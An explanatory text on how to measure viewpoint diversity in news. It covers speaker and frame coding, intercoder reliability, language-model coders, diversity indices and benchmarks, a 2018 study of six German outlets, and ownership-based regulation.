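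Coders usually record a speaker's role, so two ministers count as one kind of speaker. Masini and Van Aelst used 11 categories and recorded up to ten actors in each article. Magin and colleagues used 146 codes, condensed into eight areas of society, but recorded at most the first three actors who expressed an opinion. This limit saves work, but reporters often put officials near the top, so a tenant who appears only in the last paragraph could be missed. A growing number of American newsrooms count the speakers in their own coverage. According to *Counting on Diversity*, they either audit past coverage, keep a record as they work, or use software to monitor what they publish.

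Counting speakers is popular partly because it takes little work. An article normally gives a speaker's name and job, and one list of roles works for every subject. Viewpoints need a new list for each issue, and a coder has to interpret what people mean. Researchers who code viewpoints therefore have to concentrate on a few issues, as Magin and colleagues noted, and can't generalise beyond them. Many count speakers instead and hope that different kinds of people will say different things.

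Different kinds of speaker may not bring different viewpoints. For example, an article on a rent cap might quote the finance minister, an economics professor and the leader of the building workers' union, who all say that a cap would stop companies building flats and that the government should subsidise new building instead. Another article might quote three members of a tenants' association. One supports the cap because rent takes half her wages, one opposes it because she expects her landlord to stop doing repairs, and one wants the council to build homes and let them itself. An assessor who counted kinds of speaker to measure the diversity of viewpoints would wrongly rank the first article, which has one viewpoint, above the second, which has three.

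Magin and colleagues counted only actors who voiced an opinion, which they considered a useful middle way. This excludes people who appear in a story without giving an opinion, such as an official who explains when the vote will take place. The minister, the professor and the union leader would all still be counted, because each voices an opinion.

Researchers have seldom checked how well counts of speakers match counts of viewpoints. Voakes and colleagues did so in 1996 for coverage of a proposed law in Wisconsin. They sorted speakers into government, the private sector, people affiliated with other groups and people with no affiliation. According to Masini and Van Aelst, Voakes and colleagues found that a wide range of speakers did not ensure a wide range of viewpoints, or vice versa.

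Masini and Van Aelst's own results gave the shortcut more support. In the Flemish articles, each additional kind of speaker was associated with about 14 per cent more viewpoints, after controlling for the article's length and the type of newspaper. This is compatible with the Wisconsin result, although they took it as a challenge. Since the average article had less than one viewpoint, an increase of 14 per cent is little more than a tenth of a viewpoint. It is also a tendency across hundreds of articles, so it doesn't show what a particular article contains. The three groups of viewpoints were also very broad. A politician who called immigration a burden on the economy and one who called it a threat to national culture would both have counted as negative.

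In their statistical model, an article had a 67 per cent chance of containing only favourable viewpoints if an individual immigrant spoke in it, compared with 31 per cent if none did. They counted viewpoints that presented immigrants as victims as favourable. Immigrants who appeared only as a group, such as protesters chanting a slogan, made no significant difference. Reporters who already sympathised with immigrants may have been more likely to interview them, so the interviews did not necessarily change the coverage. But a coding scheme with a single category for immigrants would have hidden the difference between individuals and groups.

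### Viewpoints and the assumptions behind them

A viewpoint is a position on an issue together with the interpretation that supports it, so two people who both oppose a rent cap may hold different viewpoints. Anyone who counts viewpoints has to decide which differences are big enough to matter. Baden and Springer (2017), in *Conceptualizing viewpoint diversity in news discourse*, argued that most measures fail at this because they can't tell a new interpretation from a variation on an old one. Of the seven approaches they examined, counting speakers was the most common.

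Three of the others depend on disagreement. Researchers look for anyone who contradicts the official line, code how favourable the tone is, or place the coverage on a political scale. But people can disagree within one interpretation, as economists do when they argue about how much the cap will reduce the supply of flats. Two people may also reject the cap for unrelated reasons, one because they think it violates property rights and the other because they think it is too weak to help anybody.

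The remaining three concern how news describes an issue. Variety of language is a poor guide, since reporters can tell one story in many different words or use the same words for different stories. Counting topics or frames can work if researchers first read closely enough to know that their frames differ in meaning, but the results then depend entirely on that reading, and a list made for news about housing won't suit news about a war. Some researchers use very general frames or ideologies, which suit many debates. Baden and Springer thought this sometimes came close to what they wanted, although a label such as "left-wing" can cover ideas with little in common.

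Baden and Springer propose grouping frames by the assumptions behind them. They borrowed from discourse studies the idea of an interpretative repertoire, a coherent way of talking about the world based on shared assumptions. Free-market economists, for example, may explain the closure of a factory by consumers' tastes, the cost of labour or the state of the financial markets. Baden and Springer would treat these as several frames from one repertoire, because each assumes that markets explain closures. A priest who blamed the owner's greed would draw on a different repertoire.

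The coder starts by finding the frames in each article. The headline or opening usually gives the problem. The coder then works out what, according to the text, caused the problem, how readers should judge it and why, and what somebody should do about it. An article can contain more than one frame, for instance when it also reports an opponent's case.

The coder then classifies the problem, the cause and the remedy by the kind of action each involves. Baden and Springer distinguished seven kinds: believing, wanting, feeling for other people, negotiating, exchanging goods or money, making things function, and living in the natural world. The coder classifies the judgement by which of seven standards it rests on. Baden and Springer adapted these standards from the French scholars Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot. Each standard would support a different kind of remark about the rent cap.

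| Standard | What counts as good | A possible remark about the rent cap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspired | What is true, divine or amazing | Private property is sacred |
| Popular | What people want | Most voters are in favour |
| Moral | What is fair and humane | Nobody should lose a home to a richer tenant |
| Civic | What people have agreed or accept | It breaks the coalition agreement |
| Economic | What creates value | It will cost more than tenants save |
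| Functional | What works | It won't bring rents down |
| Ecological | What is sustainable | It will save fields from new estates |

Baden and Springer applied the scheme to a *Guardian* headline from February 2015 that blamed Greece's problems on the eurozone's lack of a fiscal policy. The problem, debt and weak growth, falls under exchange. The cause falls under negotiation because it is a policy that governments failed to make. The remedy combines believing with negotiating, since it calls for politicians to think again and then agree on something better. The standard is functional because the complaint is that the arrangement doesn't work. An article that blamed corrupt politicians and demanded prosecutions would use a different repertoire to describe the same insolvency.

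Last, the coder looks for combinations that recur across many articles and works out what a person would have to believe for each one to make sense. An assessor can then report how many repertoires there are, how much variation each allows, and how far their assumptions conflict. A debate is more diverse if a reader would have to choose between the repertoires than if she could accept them all. In the article with the minister, the professor and the union leader, all three give the same problem, cause, remedy and standard, so the extra speakers add no new viewpoint.

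Because the method relies on recurring patterns, it can miss an important argument that appears only once. It also can't identify a repertoire in a single short summary, although an assessor could still carry out the first two steps. The fixed categories lose some of the detail of a close reading. The method also scores views on how distinct they are, regardless of merit, so extremist views score well. Baden and Springer admitted this but also saw an advantage, because coders will notice when mainstream politicians take up radical ideas, which can't be detected by counting radical speakers.

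Counting repertoires can also mislead a liberal assessor, because parties often share a repertoire and still offer voters a real choice. If the government says that few flats will be lost because of the cap and the opposition says that many will, voters need to hear both, but an assessor counting repertoires would record only one. An assessor who uses the competitive version of the liberal model should therefore count the parties' positions separately.

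### What studies have counted in practice

Loecherbach and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles on media diversity from the two decades up to 2018. They analysed 206, of which 147 were empirical and 59 theoretical. Of the 189 that used the word "diversity" or "pluralism", 116 defined it, including 78 per cent of the theoretical articles but only 54 per cent of the empirical ones. Some researchers used "content diversity" for measures of topics, others for measures of viewpoints or actors. Loecherbach and colleagues deliberately left "television" and "radio" out of their search terms, so the figures are a better guide to research on written news than on broadcasting.

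Joris and colleagues reviewed the communication research on news diversity in the same year and found 43 dimensions in use. Both teams nevertheless identified actors, topics and viewpoints as the core ones, as Magin and colleagues pointed out. With 43 dimensions to choose from, a researcher could probably find one on which almost any outlet does well. The assessor should therefore name the dimension before she sees the results, as she does with the model of democracy.

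### Agreement between coders

If two careful people read the same article and record different viewpoints, the score depends on who did the reading. Researchers therefore ask at least two coders to work independently on a sample of articles, and calculate how closely the coders agree.

The percentage of articles on which coders agree can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders check 100 articles for the argument that immigration helps the economy. Both find it in two articles, neither finds it in 92, and they disagree about six, three in each direction. They agree on 94 per cent of the articles, but mainly because the argument is rare. Each coder recorded it five times, and if each had picked five articles at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5 per cent on average (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95).

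Cohen's kappa, a widely used coefficient, corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and can handle more than two coders.

The gap can be just as wide in real research. Masini and Van Aelst's three coders scored 0.97 on Holsti's coefficient, which doesn't correct for chance agreement, but averaged only 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha. Many content analysts treat 0.8 as good and about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Masini and Van Aelst considered 0.65 acceptable and explained that the questions about viewpoints, which are hard to code, had lowered the average. But viewpoints were one of the two variables in the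 relationship they wanted to test. Random mistakes usually make a relationship look weaker, so the true link between speakers and viewpoints could be stronger than 14 per cent. If the coders sometimes guessed the viewpoint from the speaker's job, however, the link would look stronger than it is.

Speakers seem to be easier to code. *Actor diversity (News Performance)*, an entry in a database of coding schemes, gives an average kappa of at least 0.76. Researchers can be generous in describing such figures. Hendrickx and Pakvis reported kappas between 0.68 and 0.93 for their own coding and described the range as running from "substantial" to nearly "excellent". It is better to have the number itself, reported separately for each feature, because an average can hide a feature that the coders could not agree on. Lovejoy and colleagues, cited by Hendrickx and Pakvis, found no information about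 reliability in 24 per cent of 581 content analyses from three leading journals.

### Language models as coders

Software can process far more articles than people can, but its results also need checking. Loecherbach and colleagues found 26 studies that used fully or partly automated coding, and half of them did not mention checking that the software recorded what it was supposed to.

Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, designed a recommender that can offer readers frames they have not met before. To label the articles, they used a language model trained on hand-coded American news, which assigns each article a main frame from a list of 15, such as "economic", "morality" or "crime and punishment". The model matched the human coders on 67 per cent of the American test articles. On 300 Portuguese articles it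 matched them on 53 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for a simple baseline. It did well on common frames such as "political" and badly on "morality", "fairness and equality" and "quality of life". Human coders also agreed less about those three frames, although their overall alpha was 0.78. The model is far smaller than the ones used in 2026 chatbots, so its scores don't show how well the best current systems would do.

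Mistakes of this kind can make varied coverage look uniform. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles about housing, of which 40 have a political frame, 20 an economic one, 20 a moral one and 20 one of fairness. If the software labels half of the moral and fairness articles as political, it will classify 80 per cent of the articles correctly but report 60 political articles, 20 economic ones and only ten each of the others. The site will seem to treat housing mostly as a contest between politicians, and the results will understate the moral and fairness frames, which a critical assessor particularly wants to find.

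Errors can also make a uniform supply look varied. If all 100 articles were political and the software assigned 20 of them to other frames, it would again be right about 80 per cent of them. An overall accuracy figure can't distinguish these cases. Dattawad and colleagues' results make the first more likely for rare frames, but the assessor still needs to know which labels the software gave to the articles it got wrong.

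Stance, meaning whether a text supports or opposes something, needs its own test. A model may correctly identify an economic frame in an article that quotes a landlords' forecast, but wrongly label the writer as agreeing with the forecast even though the next paragraph rebuts it.

An assessor can correct for the software's errors by having people label a random sample of the articles under review and comparing their labels with the software's in each category. If the software put half of the sample's fairness articles in the political category, she can estimate how many it misclassified in the rest. The sample has to come from the same outlets and cover the same subject, because accuracy fell so far between American and Portuguese news. If she is comparing two outlets, she needs a sample from each, because software that makes more mistakes on one can make their coverage look different when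 it isn't.

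## Setting a benchmark and calculating a score

Counting gives an assessor a set of shares, such as the share of a site's coverage that went to each position on the rent cap. To judge them she needs a benchmark, the shares she would expect from a good news supply, and a formula that turns the difference between the actual and expected shares into a score. The benchmark usually matters more than the formula. Suppose half the public supports the cap, 30 per cent want subsidised building instead, 15 per cent want a much stricter cap and 5 per cent want to abolish private letting. Two common benchmarks are equal space for each position and space in proportion to public support. A site that gave each position a quarter of its space would score perfectly on the first and rather badly on the second.

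### Equal space or proportional space

Under open diversity, the benchmark is 25 per cent for each position. Under reflective diversity, it is each position's share of public support: 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. Open diversity gives the people who want to abolish private letting five times their share of the public, and gives the cap's supporters half of theirs. Reflective diversity gives the abolitionists one quotation in twenty, which leaves little room to explain an idea that most readers have never considered.

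In *Diversity as a Media Policy Goal*, McQuail and van Cuilenburg (1983) used the Netherlands as a case study for a way of evaluating media diversity. Dutch broadcasting already had a reflective rule. The government gave airtime to private broadcasting associations according to their membership, and the differences among the associations were much like those within Dutch society, according to the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy's *A Coherent Media Policy* (1982). A joint body coordinated television news and current affairs bulletins, so the rule mostly shaped the associations' own programmes. Even so, the system shows how much depends on the measure of society, because people who joined no association added nothing to any group's airtime.

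Jan van Cuilenburg later argued in *On competition, access and diversity in media, old and new* (1999) that researchers should always compare media diversity with the relevant variation in society. For the rent cap, an assessor could use an opinion poll, the parties' votes, their seats in parliament or the membership of tenants' and landlords' groups, and each would give a different benchmark. She could also poll only tenants, who might favour the stricter cap far more than the public as a whole.

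A deeper objection to reflective diversity is that it starts from the existing balance of forces and so tends to confirm the position of groups that are already strong, as Karppinen explains in *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*. News also helps to create the balance it is supposed to reflect. If nobody hears the case for abolishing private letting, few people will support it, and the next poll will again justify giving it one quotation in twenty.

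Open diversity avoids that circle but depends heavily on the list of positions. Each position on the list gets a full share, so splitting one position into two doubles its space. Open diversity can also treat a baseless claim as equal to a well-supported one. *Responsive diversity* (2020) proposes a version that tries to address this, in which journalists give all opinions equal room but also respond to citizens' concerns by putting the information into perspective. The article calls the older idea of mirroring society obsolete. That seems too strong for an election guide, since readers may reasonably want to know which parties are large.

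Karppinen reports that McQuail distinguished four ideals: reflection, equality, choice and openness. Reflection corresponds to reflective diversity, and equality, not openness, corresponds to open diversity. Choice means the range of options for consumers. Openness in McQuail's sense means valuing new ideas and voices for their own sake, so a regulator who promises it has not promised equal space.

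Which benchmarks are suitable depends on the chosen model of democracy. Loecherbach and colleagues match the reflective benchmark to liberal theories in which news should mirror society, and the open benchmark to deliberative theories. Under critical theories, minorities and speakers outside government should get a deliberately generous share of coverage. In liberal theories that put individual choice first, the test is whether users are satisfied, which cannot be determined from the distribution of coverage.

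### Graded political equality

German-speaking researchers have developed a compromise for political parties called graded political equality. Larger parties get more space, so that voters can see which ones matter most, but smaller parties get more than a proportional share. Magin and colleagues applied it to the six parliamentary groups in the German Bundestag of 2018. They gave the conservative CDU/CSU and the social democratic SPD a weight of two each, and the other four a weight of one each. The weights add up to eight, so each large party should get a quarter of the space and each small one an eighth.

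| Party | Share of seats (%) | Equal space (%) | Graded equality (%) | Average share in six outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 35 | 16.7 | 25 | 39.3 |
| SPD | 21 | 16.7 | 25 | 22.2 |
| AfD | 12 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| FDP | 11 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| The Left | 10 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Greens | 9 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 6.5 |

The last column doesn't add up to 100 because some of the people quoted belonged to no party. The four small parties held 42 per cent of the seats, and graded equality would have given them half the space. They received less than a quarter of the six parties' coverage, so even strict proportionality would have given them much more. The CDU/CSU and the SPD governed together that year, and journalists everywhere give governments the most attention.

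Magin and colleagues measured each outlet's distance from graded equality as the average deviation across all pairs of parties. The news magazine *Spiegel* did best with 2.0 percentage points and the tabloid *BILD* worst with 7.3. These scores are useful for ranking the outlets but are a poor guide to how close each came to the standard. Even in *Spiegel*, the CDU/CSU appeared almost ten times as often as the FDP, when the standard allows twice as often.

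Any such compromise requires someone to draw a line between large and small. The CDU/CSU, with 35 per cent of the seats, gets the same weight as the SPD, with 21 per cent, while the SPD gets twice the weight of the AfD, with 12 per cent. Seats at least provide an official ranking, but positions on the rent cap have none, so an assessor would have to defend her own. If she doubled the weight of the two most popular positions, the benchmark would be 33, 33, 17 and 17 per cent.

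### Variety, balance and disparity

A benchmark sets out how coverage should be divided, but "diverse" can also refer to how many positions there are and how much they differ. Loecherbach and colleagues use a framework by Andrew Stirling that separates diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly coverage is spread over them) and disparity (how different they are from each other).

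Variety, balance and disparity can each improve while another gets worse. A site that spends 97 per cent of its rent coverage on the government's position and one per cent on each of three others has more variety but far less balance than a site that divides its space equally between two positions. A third site might give equal space to forecasts that the rent cap will remove 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 flats from the market. It would have good variety and perfect balance but very little disparity, because the forecasts differ only in the number of flats lost.

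Most of the empirical studies reviewed by Loecherbach and colleagues reported only variety, usually as counts or percentages. The review found few direct measures of disparity, and most of those were automated. Software can measure how much the words of two articles overlap. This is more useful for detecting that several newspapers have printed the same agency report than for telling viewpoints apart.

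Comparing items in pairs also ignores how the items are similar, as van Dam (2019) points out in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*. Suppose three articles each raise two concerns about the rent cap. In one set, all three mention the supply of flats, and each adds a concern of its own: repairs, taxes or evictions. In another set, the articles mention supply and repairs, repairs and taxes, and supply and taxes. Any two articles in either set share exactly one concern, so a score based on pairs would be the same for both sets, even though the first covers four concerns and the second only three. Van Dam also notes that researchers have no single agreed method for measuring variety, balance and disparity together, so an assessor will usually have to report disparity separately, for example by saying which positions rest on the same assumptions.

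### From shares to scores

The most common scores combine variety and balance. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use for market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

n is the number of positions on the list, and each p is one position's share of the coverage, written as a fraction. If coverage of the rent cap matches public opinion, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365. The effective number is 1 divided by 0.365, or about 2.7, which means the coverage is as concentrated as if it were split equally among about 2.7 positions. An equal split among four positions gives an HHI of 0.25 and an effective number of 4.

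The lowest possible HHI depends on the length of the list, since ten equal positions would give 0.10. Researchers therefore often use a normalised version:

Normalised HHI = (HHI − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

The normalised HHI runs from 0, when every position gets the same space, to 1, when one position gets all of it. Proportional coverage of the rent cap scores (0.365 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.153. Some researchers report Simpson's D, which is 1 minus the HHI, or the chance that two quotations picked at random take different positions. Here it is 63.5 per cent. If there are few quotations, the two should be picked with replacement. A higher score means more variety under Simpson's D but more concentration under the HHI, which is easy to overlook when comparing studies.

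Shannon entropy comes from information theory and is low when one can easily guess which position a random quotation takes:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Four equal positions give the maximum of 2, because identifying one of four equally likely options takes two yes-or-no questions. Proportional coverage gives 1.65. Dividing this by the maximum, log₂ n, gives a relative entropy of 0.82, and raising 2 to the power of 1.65 gives an effective number of 3.1. This is higher than the 2.7 from the HHI because entropy gives small positions more weight. Entropy can also show how much one outlet adds to the diversity of the combined supply. The media researcher Heikki Hellman calculated it for a group of television channels together, then removed one channel after another and recorded how the total changed.

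The HHI and entropy both give their best score to equal shares, so an assessor who uses either as a measure of quality has adopted the open benchmark, perhaps without noticing. Loecherbach and colleagues note that the choice of benchmark makes no difference when society divides evenly between two categories, as it roughly does between women and men, because equal space is then also proportional space.

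For any other benchmark she needs a score that includes the benchmark itself. The simplest is the overlap between two distributions:

Overlap = 1 − ½ × (|p₁ − d₁| + |p₂ − d₂| + … + |pₙ − dₙ|)

Each d is a position's share in the benchmark, and the vertical bars mean that every difference counts as positive. Halving the sum avoids counting the same space twice, once where it is in excess and once where it is missing. If the site gives the four positions equal space, its differences from public opinion are 25, 5, 10 and 20 percentage points. Half their sum is 30 points, so the overlap is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The site would have to shift 30 per cent of its coverage to other positions to match the public.

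In the Cologne master's thesis *Measurement of Content Diversity in Personalized Radio Streams*, Terhalle attributes this formula to Richard van der Wurff and van Cuilenburg, who used it for both kinds of diversity. Replacing each d with 1/n gives their score for open diversity. The thesis omits the formula's vertical bars, so the positive and negative differences cancel out and every news supply would score a perfect 1. When converting entropy into an effective number, the thesis also adds terms that should be multiplied, which would give 5.7 instead of 4 for four equal positions. Errors like these are easy to copy, but an assessor can catch them by testing a formula on a case whose answer she already knows.

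The scores for three ways of covering the rent cap look like this:

| Coverage of the four positions (%) | Normalised HHI (0 is most even) | Overlap with public opinion | Overlap with graded benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Proportional: 50, 30, 15, 5 | 0.153 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Graded: 33, 33, 17, 17 | 0.037 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Equal coverage does better than proportional coverage on the normalised HHI, worse on overlap with public opinion, and equally well on the graded benchmark. The coverage and the accuracy of the arithmetic are the same in every column, so two assessors who disagreed over these results would be disagreeing about the benchmark. They could settle it only by going back to what they think the news is for.

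### Six German outlets in 2018

Magin and colleagues tried several benchmarks on the same news. They collected coverage of German domestic politics from eight weeks of 2018, a year without a national election. Parliament was not sitting in some of those weeks. They used the printed or broadcast versions of *FAZ*, a conservative quality newspaper; *BILD*; *Rheinische Post*, a regional newspaper; *Spiegel*; *Tagesschau*, the main public television newscast; and *RTL Aktuell*, a commercial one. They searched for party names and words such as "parliament" and "demonstration", which also caught political items outside the politics pages. The final sample had 1,663 items, including 618 from *FAZ* and only 149 from *Spiegel*.

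The team calculated the normalised HHI of topics for both models of democracy, since both favour a wide range. The index shows only how evenly coverage is spread, so they also checked whether the topics were relevant. Under the liberal model, news should follow the elected parliament, and under the deliberative model it should pick up what civil society raises. The team coded the topics of 1,415 parliamentary activities and press releases from parliamentary groups, and of 778 press releases from 104 civil society organisations. They then correlated these two agendas with each outlet's coverage of seven policy fields. A correlation of 1 would mean that the outlet's emphasis rose and fell exactly in step with the agenda, and 0 that there was no such link.

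The test of who spoke also differed between the two models. For the liberal model, "Judging News Diversity" divided the number of actors from the executive (the government and head of state) by the number from parliament and the parties. For the deliberative model, it divided the same number by the number of actors from civil society.

| Outlet | Topic concentration (normalised HHI) | Correlation with parliament's agenda | Correlation with civil society's agenda | Executive actors per parliamentary or party actor | Executive actors per civil society actor |
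|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FAZ* | 0.013 | 0.82 | −0.03 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| *Rheinische Post* | 0.024 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| *Tagesschau* | 0.027 | −0.21 | −0.32 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| *RTL Aktuell* | 0.030 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| *BILD* | 0.041 | −0.03 | −0.47 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| *Spiegel* | 0.046 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 2.6 | 9.4 |

No outlet concentrated on a few topics, and *FAZ* had the most even spread. *FAZ* also followed parliament's priorities closely, but its coverage had no connection with civil society's. None of the other five outlets matched civil society's priorities much better, and *BILD* tended to emphasise topics that civil society organisations did not. The executive dominated in every outlet, and even in *FAZ* government figures outnumbered civil society speakers by almost four to one.

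The ratios are skewed because coders recorded only the first three actors in each item. Magin and colleagues accepted that this may have favoured the political centre, but thought that naming officials first itself reflects journalists' focus on elites. Neither model specifies an acceptable ratio, so a reader can see that 14.7 is worse than 3.9 for a deliberative democrat, but not whether 2 would be good enough.

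Further indicators changed the ranking again. Policy issues, as opposed to political manoeuvring and institutions, made up 74.8 per cent of *FAZ*'s items and 56.2 per cent of *Spiegel*'s, which counts against *Spiegel* in a deliberative assessment. But *Spiegel* was among the best at discursivity, which the team measured by whether an item gave causes, possible solutions, background and evaluations from at least two actors. *Rheinische Post* and *Tagesschau* were best at keeping journalists' opinions out of news items and writing in an unemotional style, both of which matter more in the liberal model. Nearly all the outlets were civil nearly all the time, though *Spiegel* was slightly less so.

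As the team had expected, the results depended on the choice of democratic model. Overall, *Spiegel* looked somewhat better in a liberal assessment and *RTL Aktuell* somewhat better in a deliberative one. More surprisingly, an outlet's results often differed more between two indicators for the same model than between the two models. *Tagesschau* devoted much of its coverage to policy and to matters affecting society as a whole, but its priorities matched neither parliament's nor civil society's. An assessor who names her model but uses only one indicator therefore leaves the important choice of indicator unexplained.

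None of the six outlets met the ideal of either model. Magin and colleagues were cautious about blaming the outlets, because a newscast of 15 or 20 minutes can't offer the range or depth of a daily newspaper, and quality newspapers alone would serve many citizens badly. They also warned that one outlet can't represent its whole type. Their results are best read as a test of the measures, which had several weaknesses that an assessor could easily repeat.

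### Thresholds borrowed from markets

To interpret the normalised HHI, Magin and colleagues used bands from research on market concentration. A score below 0.15 counts as diverse, 0.15 to 0.25 as moderately concentrated, and anything higher as highly concentrated. All six outlets scored below 0.05 on topics, but the test is very hard to fail, and an outlet could pass with a range of topics that few readers would call wide. With nine topics, for example, it could devote 45 per cent of its political coverage to migration, divide the rest equally among the other eight, and still score under 0.15.

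Competition authorities apply bands like these to the plain HHI, which is higher than the normalised one unless a single firm has the whole market. On the plain index, *Spiegel*'s topics score 0.152, just outside the diverse band. The difference is larger for speakers, whom the team sorted into eight areas of society. The normalised scores put *FAZ*, *Rheinische Post* and *Spiegel* in the diverse band and the other three outlets in the moderate one. The plain scores, calculated from the same published shares, put no outlet in the diverse band. *FAZ* is in the moderate band at 0.21, *Spiegel* is on the edge of the highly concentrated band, and the other four are inside it.

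Neither set of verdicts has much authority. Economists chose the bands to warn of firms with too much market power, and the bands don't show how many topics or speakers a citizen needs. An assessor learns more by comparing an outlet with similar ones, its own past, or a benchmark based on the outlet's purpose.

### Merged and missing categories

Magin and colleagues said that normalising makes scores comparable even when the number of categories differs. It gives every list of categories the same minimum and maximum score, but the score still depends on how the coder defines the categories. In the rent example, proportional coverage scores 0.153 with four positions. If a coder merges the two smallest into "other", the shares become 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the same coverage scores 0.07, which makes it look less than half as concentrated.

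Leaving out categories distorts the score even more. Suppose a site gives half its space to supporters of the cap and half to those who want subsidised building, and ignores the other two positions. Someone who counts only the positions she found will set n at 2 and report a perfect score of 0, while someone who counts all four will report 0.33. The list of positions therefore has to come from outside the coverage, for instance from submissions to the parliamentary committee.

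Merging groups into one category can hide a conflict between them. The German study's civil society category included both tenants' and landlords' groups, so an outlet that quoted only landlords would have the same civil society share as one that quoted both equally. The team counted 29 kinds of civil society actor separately for two other indicators, but the ratio of executive to civil society actors doesn't use that detail.

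How actors are categorised can also decide which outlet comes last. *RTL Aktuell* had the worst ratio of executive to civil society actors, at 14.7. But 17.7 per cent of its actors were ordinary citizens, whom the team coded separately, compared with 5.4 per cent in *FAZ*. Deliberative theories value citizens, as experts on their own lives, as well as organised groups. Counting citizens as civil society lowers *RTL Aktuell*'s ratio to 2.3, the lowest of the six, and *FAZ*'s to 2.5. A deliberative democrat could defend leaving citizens out, because interviews with passers-by add little to an argument about policy, or including them, because organisations don't speak for everybody.

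Merging also affects how far the coding can be trusted, because the team tested agreement between coders only after condensing the detailed codes. The coefficient was a high 0.92 for actors but 0.69 for topics, even with the shorter list. Raw percentage agreement can't have been higher on the detailed codes than on the merged ones.

### Small samples

A small sample makes news look more concentrated than it is. If an outlet's coverage were perfectly even, an assessor who drew N quotations at random would still find a normalised HHI of about 1/N on average, because chance would give some positions more quotations than others. The error is negligible with 500 quotations, but with 20 it is 0.05, larger than any topic score in the German study.

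*Spiegel*'s result for civil society actors rests on a small sample. The study covered 149 items from the magazine and recorded at most three actors in each, or 447 in total. Civil society actors made up 4.6 per cent, so there were at most about 20 of them, spread over 29 possible kinds of organisation. The study reports that 34 per cent of the kinds appeared in *Spiegel* and 83 per cent in *FAZ*, but *FAZ* had four times as many items in the sample and more than twice the share of civil society actors. Part of the gap arises because *FAZ* had more chances to include each kind. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw the same number of actors from each outlet and average the results.

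The correlations with the two agendas have a different weakness, which is that each rests on only seven policy fields. With seven points, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. *FAZ*'s 0.82 with parliament is above that threshold, but *Spiegel*'s 0.66 is below it. Most of the differences between outlets in those columns could be due to chance. The civil society agenda also depends on which organisations the researchers chose, because Germany has no systematic register to draw them from. It is based on press releases, which poor or informal groups may never write.

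### The maximum is not the optimum

Loecherbach and colleagues found that many researchers assume without argument that more diversity is better. Only three of the articles they reviewed explicitly discussed where the limit should be. Ranking outlets by score encourages this mistake. *FAZ* scored 0.013 on topic concentration and *Spiegel* 0.046, so *FAZ* appears to have done better, but *Spiegel* is a news magazine, which exists partly to examine a few subjects in depth. A perfect score of 0 would have required each outlet to give culture, education and sport as much of its political coverage as migration, the dominant issue of the period. Neither liberal nor deliberative theory requires that, since both also hold that news should focus attention on shared problems.

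Maximising the diversity of viewpoints can make the news worse. If the rent-cap site gives a fifth of its space to a claim that the housing shortage is a hoax and divides the rest equally among the four real positions, its effective number of positions rises from 4 to 5. Loecherbach and colleagues raise the same difficulty about science denial and anti-democratic ideas. An index can't be used to settle whether such views belong on the list of positions, and a benchmark that reflects society would have to include them if enough people held them.

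An assessor can set conditions before she looks at the coverage, instead of rewarding the highest score. For the rent cap, she might require at least a tenth of the space for every position that has at least 5 per cent public support or a formal submission to the parliamentary committee. No position would get more than half, and the site would have to correct any false factual claim it reports. Equal and graded coverage would both meet the limits on space, but proportional coverage would fail because it would give the abolitionists only 5 per cent. If two sites meet all the conditions, she has no reason to prefer the one with the more even shares.

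## Judging ownership and the supply of outlets

Regulators who want diverse news mostly look at who owns the outlets, because coding articles is slow and an American regulator that graded broadcasters' opinions would face First Amendment objections. If many owners reliably produced many viewpoints, an assessor could judge diversity from a list of owners and would hardly need to read the news.

### From many owners to many viewpoints

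American lawyers usually trace the idea to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States*, a 1945 antitrust judgment. The Associated Press (AP) was a news agency run as a cooperative by its member newspapers, and its by-laws stopped members from selling news to non-members and made it hard for a member's local competitor to join. AP argued that other agencies existed and that anyone could read its reports by buying a member newspaper. It also claimed First Amendment protection. The Court replied that the amendment rests on the assumption that the public needs "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources", and that a right to publish did not include a right to combine to keep others from publishing.

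Media policymakers have long used the phrase, but the case offers little support for the idea that more owners mean more variety. The justices described an assumption and cited no evidence for it. The remedy also opened AP's service to more newspapers, so readers might have had more papers to choose from but found the same foreign news in all of them.

In 1975 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned companies from buying both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same place. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1978, ruling that the FCC could reasonably expect separate ownership to make diverse viewpoints more likely. The FCC's *Broadcast Ownership Rules, Cross-Ownership of Broadcast Stations and Newspapers* (2003) gives the full reasoning. Owners choose what their outlets publish, so more independent owners will probably make a wider range of choices. An authority reviewing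 a merger applies the same reasoning, since a takeover removes an owner and may remove a viewpoint.

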